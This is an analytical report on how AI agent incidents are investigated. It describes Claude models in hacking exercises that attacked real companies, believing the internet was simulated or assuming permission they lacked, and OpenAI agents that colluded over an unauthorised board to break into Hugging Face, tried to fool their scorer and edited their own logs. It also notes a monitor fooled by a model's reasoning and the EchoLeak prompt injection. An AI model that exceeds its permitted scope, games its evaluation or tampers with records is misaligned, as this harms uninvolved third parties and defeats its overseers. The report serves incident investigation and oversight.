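The model's behaviour depended on what it accepted as true. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off in every replay. When they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated, or replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never backed off. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences people insert into a model's reasoning often have little effect, so these results are fairly strong evidence that the belief mattered.

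Negligence therefore best describes most of this run, because the model tried to find out the truth but misread evidence that pointed mostly the other way. The NLA output also hints at something worse, with signs that the model was constructing reasons to continue after it had established that its internet access was real. In 225 of 300 answers to follow-up questions, the model said it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that this target was simulated. The NLA output showed stable signs of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Those answers are a useful control, but ten cases is a small sample.

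### Opus 4.7 and the missing permission

Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It did not believe it was in a simulation, and its reasoning described a real website with real users. When Anthropic asked during the attack whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system.

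Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. In replays of key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 always acknowledged that it had none, so it could evidently work this out but had not tried to.

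The researchers then edited its transcript to separate the two beliefs.

| Added to the transcript | Replays that engaged with the company's system | Replays that went beyond reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

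More evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, as one would expect if the model already believed this. Evidence about permission changed it a lot, but the notice and the note, like the clarified prompt in the shutdown tests, gave orders as well as information, and the orders could explain the change. A cleaner test would give the model a list of the organisations taking part in the exercise, without this company on it and without any instructions.

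There is little sign that Opus 4.7 believed its action was forbidden, so this was probably not a knowing violation. Recklessness is more plausible. When the researchers asked it to assign probabilities to several explanations, its average answers were 47% for a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% for a system built for the exercise and 25% for a real company with no connection to it. A one-in-four chance of attacking an uninvolved company is far too high to ignore. However, the model gave that estimate only when asked. If it never considered the possibility while working, negligence would describe its conduct better.

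The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they were unrelated. Anthropic has studied this case much less, so any label is provisional, but the limited evidence suggests negligence.

### What the models were trying to do

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned exercise. The models did not coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of their actions. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit after it accidentally made its target unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times.

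One experiment on the research model comes close to the behavioural test of intention that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues proposed. The researchers changed the model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if an environment failure made it impossible. When the model had this option at the point where its target disappeared, it quit within four turns in every replay. A model that wanted to break into other systems as an end in itself should have carried on. The new instructions may also have changed what the model believed, because they included the information that its environment could fail. It might otherwise have thought that the target had moved and that finding it was part of the challenge. When the researchers offered the same option later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

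Whether an agent intended an action also depends on how the action is described. Mythos 5 certainly meant to publish a malicious package and to use the credentials it obtained. Whether it meant to attack a real company depends on whether it believed the company was real. The break-in was a means of getting the flag, so it was intended rather than a side effect.

### How far to trust the assessment

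Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its methods. Language models graded most of the outputs, and people could not check them all. Edited transcripts and simulated tool outputs may not look authentic. The replays also start in the middle of a run, so the model may continue bad behaviour already under way. The company has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as replays with and without an edit, and less in any single percentage.

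The company says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But those are also the methods that rely on the model's own account, which had misled the company in July. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's account.

A model's stated belief can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors, built mainly to catch sabotage, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

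The company also simulated the incident to compare models over 150 runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said it believed, this time correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The experiment shows how the models act when they believe a situation is at least partly fake, but it cannot show whether they would wrongly reach that conclusion on the real internet.

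### The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face

Also in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to a security benchmark. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI and reached a different conclusion about the agents' motive.

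Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but they believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. The researchers conclude that the agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, in the hope of fooling it.

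The belief was false. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Correcting the belief would have removed their main reason for the attack, but they would still have cheated.

Much of the evidence for this motive is what the agents wrote, and that kind of evidence had misled Anthropic. But the agents' actions also support it. They already had the answers but did not simply submit them. They warned newcomers not to look at the answers because they thought having seen one would count against an agent. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information about the scorer. An agent that only wanted an answer key would have had little reason to do any of this.

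According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers. This is much closer to a knowing violation than anything in the Claude incidents. The agents' admissions are also better evidence than Mythos 5's talk of a simulation, because an admission does not excuse the action. However, some agents were following assignments from others and may have thought these were legitimate. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation's scope did not include whether this explained their behaviour.

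At least 20% of the agents also showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of a way to do so. Wherever the investigators saw agents reason about this, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer, apparently not people. The transcripts are weaker evidence if the agents could edit them. The investigators found only obvious, small-scale changes but could not rule out subtler ones.

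OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

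Wijk and colleagues could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, or replay its decisions with different evidence as Anthropic had done with its own models, because OpenAI had deactivated it. This is the most serious limit on any finding about motive. They also had to leave much of the reading of the transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed.

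METR has also agreed to investigate the Claude incidents, on broader terms. Anthropic says the investigators can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early November 2026, so there is no independent verdict yet to compare with Anthropic's. METR released two other publications that autumn on different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. A November report on how fast Anthropic is developing its models is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

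## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how far to trust what the Claude models said about their own beliefs. These disagreements are hard to settle from separate results, because two people can accept every result and still draw different conclusions. Safety engineers handle this with an *assurance case*, a written argument that starts from one claim about a system, breaks it into steps, gives the evidence for each step and lists the remaining doubts. Anyone who disagrees can point to the step they reject.

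### A case for one claim

Suppose a company wants to show that its driverless van stops when it cannot tell whether a person is in its path. The company first has to make the claim precise. With the scores used earlier, the van should brake if it estimates more than a 6% chance of hitting a person, so "cannot tell" could mean that its estimate is between 6% and 94%. "Stops" could mean that, when driving on city streets at up to 30 mph, the van halts before reaching whatever is ahead.

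| Step | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When its view is poor, the van represents the matter as uncertain | On clips with glare, fog and half-hidden people, a probe gives middling readings, and about 30% of the clips it reads as 30% contain a person | The probe's percentage may not be the van's own estimate |
| That uncertainty makes it brake | Editing the activations from "no person" to "uncertain" makes it brake, and random edits of the same size do not | In rare situations, braking may depend on something else |
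| It brakes soon enough | Track tests at 30 mph on wet roads | Worn tyres, ice |
| It behaves the same way outside tests | Records of ordinary journeys | They contain few uncertain moments |

If the company is 95% sure of each of the four steps, it can be only 80% to 95% sure that all four hold, depending on how the doubts are related. More testing reduces doubt slowly. Even if the van stops in time in all 300 track tests, its true failure rate under those conditions could still be about 1%.

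The claim also leaves out the most dangerous situation, in which the van is certain and wrong. A van that is certain a pedestrian is a shadow can drive into them without violating the claim, so the company must show separately that such errors are rare. A system can also fail to work out what something is without registering any uncertainty. The Uber car in Tempe alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second while it kept driving. A safety case for that car would have had to count rapid relabelling as a sign that the car could not tell what the object was.

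The University of York publishes templates for such arguments in AMLAS (2021), its guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems. The six stages of the guidance cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. For the van, developers would have to show that their data include people in poor light, and that the trained component detects people accurately in examples kept out of training. The guidance organises evidence from outputs thoroughly, but a component could meet such requirements without anyone showing that its braking depends on a belief about a person. The company would have to add that step itself.

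### Combining findings

An investigator looking into a past action usually has several inconclusive findings. One way to combine them is to start with the odds that a hypothesis is true and multiply those odds by each finding's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the finding turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

Take the agent that deleted a folder of customer records. Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that it knew what the folder held. The agent's reasoning contains a remark that somebody will miss these files, which is three times as likely if it knew. Another language model then reads the transcript and concludes that the agent knew, which is twice as likely if it did. Multiplying gives

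1/4 × 3 × 2 = 3/2,

or odds of 3 to 2 that the agent knew (60%).

This is valid only if neither result helps to predict the other once we know whether the agent knew. Here both results come from the same reasoning text. Suppose the second model labels 90% of transcripts that contain such a remark "it knew", and 15% of those that don't, whether or not the agent really knew.

| Finding | How often, if the agent knew | How often, if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
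| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reasoning contains the remark | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The second model concludes that the agent knew | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| The second model concludes this about a transcript with the remark | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The second model has a ratio of 2 on its own, but only because it tends to detect the remark. Once the investigator has counted the remark, the model's verdict adds nothing, and the odds stay at 3 to 4 (43%). A real second reader might add a little by noticing something else in the text. Rerunning the agent with different evidence would be a better second test.

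A test that finds nothing also has a likelihood ratio, often close to 1. Suppose 30% of agents that knew would try to hide the deletion, compared with 10% of agents that didn't know. Finding no attempt has a ratio of 70/90, which lowers the odds that the agent knew from 3:2 (60%) to 7:6 (54%).

These rates usually come from models with planted answers, and those models may not be representative, so an investigator should try a range of values. If the ratio for the remark could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5, the final probability in the original calculation ranges from 43% to 71%.

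People will also disagree about the starting odds. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that reasonable observers will start out sceptical of claims that a model is misaligned, partly because alarming behaviour has so often had an innocent explanation and partly because sensational reports have made people wary. This scepticism matters less if the tests are independent. An observer who starts at odds of 1 to 4 needs four independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, to pass 90%, and one who starts at 1 to 20 needs five. Five findings that all rest on one remark might not bring either observer to 90%.

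The probability needed depends on the decision being made. If treating a knowing agent as a confused one is ten times as bad as the opposite error, the developer should act as if the agent knew whenever the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 60%, it would be sensible to remove the agent's permission to delete files, but premature to announce that the model is misaligned. The post describes many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model, such as accepting a less useful model in exchange for closer monitoring, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power.

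### What to save

None of these tests is possible if the records are gone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to work out which records an investigator needs. It traces incidents to three kinds of cause. System factors are choices made in development, such as the training data. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. The first three of these failures are close to what this report calls perception, reasoning and selection.

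Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish these instructions from its user's requests or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that to find out, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after Microsoft's fix.

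For the agent that deleted the folder, the essential records would be these:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Every input, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and what the tools returned | What evidence the agent had |
| The full transcript, with reasoning, actions and times | What it wrote and did, and in what order |
| A snapshot of the file system before the deletion | What was really in the folder |
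| The exact model version, its settings and the software around it | Whether a rerun uses the same agent |
| The ability to run that model again, preferably with access to its activations | Which beliefs the deletion depended on |

If the inputs, transcript and model all survive, an investigator can recompute the activations by running the text through the model again, so storing them is usually unnecessary.

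The model forensics researchers consider the transcript and file-system snapshots the minimum evidence. They also want developers to monitor their internal coding agents with few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work. Even with good records, a rerun may differ from the original if the agent used live websites that have since changed. The researchers suggest having a language model simulate the missing responses, although the agent may notice that something is wrong.

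Privacy and storage costs limit what companies keep. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. They recommend keeping full logs for an initial period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and using longer periods for risky work such as making purchases. Late discoveries are a good reason to keep logs longer. The January incident in Anthropic's security tests came to light only months afterwards, and a 30-day limit on those transcripts would have left little to investigate.

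The agent may also tamper with the record. After the Hugging Face attack, in which agents falsified small parts of some transcripts, METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, an agent should not be able to write to the only copy of its log.

### What the rules ask for

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires realistic testing to show that an autonomous weapon works as anticipated. The weapon must also complete an engagement within limits consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further input. This resembles the claim about the van, but the intentions are those of people, and a weapon could pass by behaving correctly. The department's 2025 test guidebook discusses instruments for a system's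 internal states, but it is only guidance.

Recording rules for automated vehicles mostly cover events and sensor data. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. California requires autonomous vehicles to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. An investigator could use these records to establish what the car did and what sensor data it received. Neither rule requires a record of how the system classified an object, such as the label "bicycle" in Uber's log.

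In the EU, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. (Road vehicles mostly come under separate rules.) Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and to investigate them. Until they have informed the authorities, providers must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what caused the incident.

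The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in another chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

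Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, the Hugging Face attack falls under the Act's serious-incident obligation. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice called for a root cause analysis, including the factors that contributed to the system's outputs. A false belief could be one of those factors, so this analysis comes closer to addressing why a system acted. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to base it on.

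California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a test of intention. Among other incidents, developers must report when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in the ordinary sense is intentional, so a developer may have to judge what its model was trying to do before it knows whether to report the incident. The law sets no standard of evidence for that judgement.

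### Who should judge

The developer has the model, the records and the staff who know how it was trained, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. A developer can correct itself, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its reassuring account of the Claude incidents, but outsiders could not have run the experiments that led to that correction.

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would ask what motives drove the behaviour, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances. They would also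 check whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause.

Establishing what a system believed and intended requires more than transcripts. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could also have models trained without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would help explain how a motive arose, which replaying the situation can't do.

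Cost is a serious objection to full investigations. METR expects one to take weeks or months, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits, provided by OpenAI, for a much shorter one. METR had documented 44 incidents across the industry by May 2026, and investigating all of them at that price would cost about $18 million in computing. Most would probably cost less, since few involve more than a thousand agents, and the total is small compared with what AI companies spend on computing. A shortage of skilled investigators may be a bigger constraint than money, which is a reason to begin with narrower inquiries, as METR suggests, and reserve full ones for the worst cases.

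Developers also object that openness would reveal secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended heavy redactions in a METR report on the speed of the company's research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That argument is reasonable for research methods but weaker for an incident, where the main question is what an agent believed and wanted, though the agent's reasoning can reveal something about its training. OpenAI, for example, allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty of the more than one hundred passages of raw reasoning in their private report.

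The most difficult problem is access that depends on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then twice invited them back after they raised problems with the data. They praise its cooperation, but say they were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell from the finished report which wording these concerns affected, so it is useful that the investigators disclosed them.

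Anthropic has since offered better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They can publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Some evaluators with narrower access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, although bank inspectors do not need an invitation from the bank.

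A public investigator would not need one either. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who want a US federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has the resources to examine the systems involved, and can work with groups like METR. They note that no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise. Congress has sent OpenAI questions, and a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026) includes a question about whether the company withheld information from the outside investigators. But The Next Web points out that a list of questions is not a subpoena. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would require independent security audits by government-accredited auditors, but auditing a model's security is different from investigating why it acted.

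Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach, providing for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. This makes it easier for a company to be frank. A similar body for AI agents would need staff who can run the experiments, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack that expertise. They also want some findings or incident data made public so that a confidential inquiry remains accountable.

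Legal powers would be especially useful for getting evidence about motives. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the attackers' actions without relying on OpenAI, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and the model that produced most of it.
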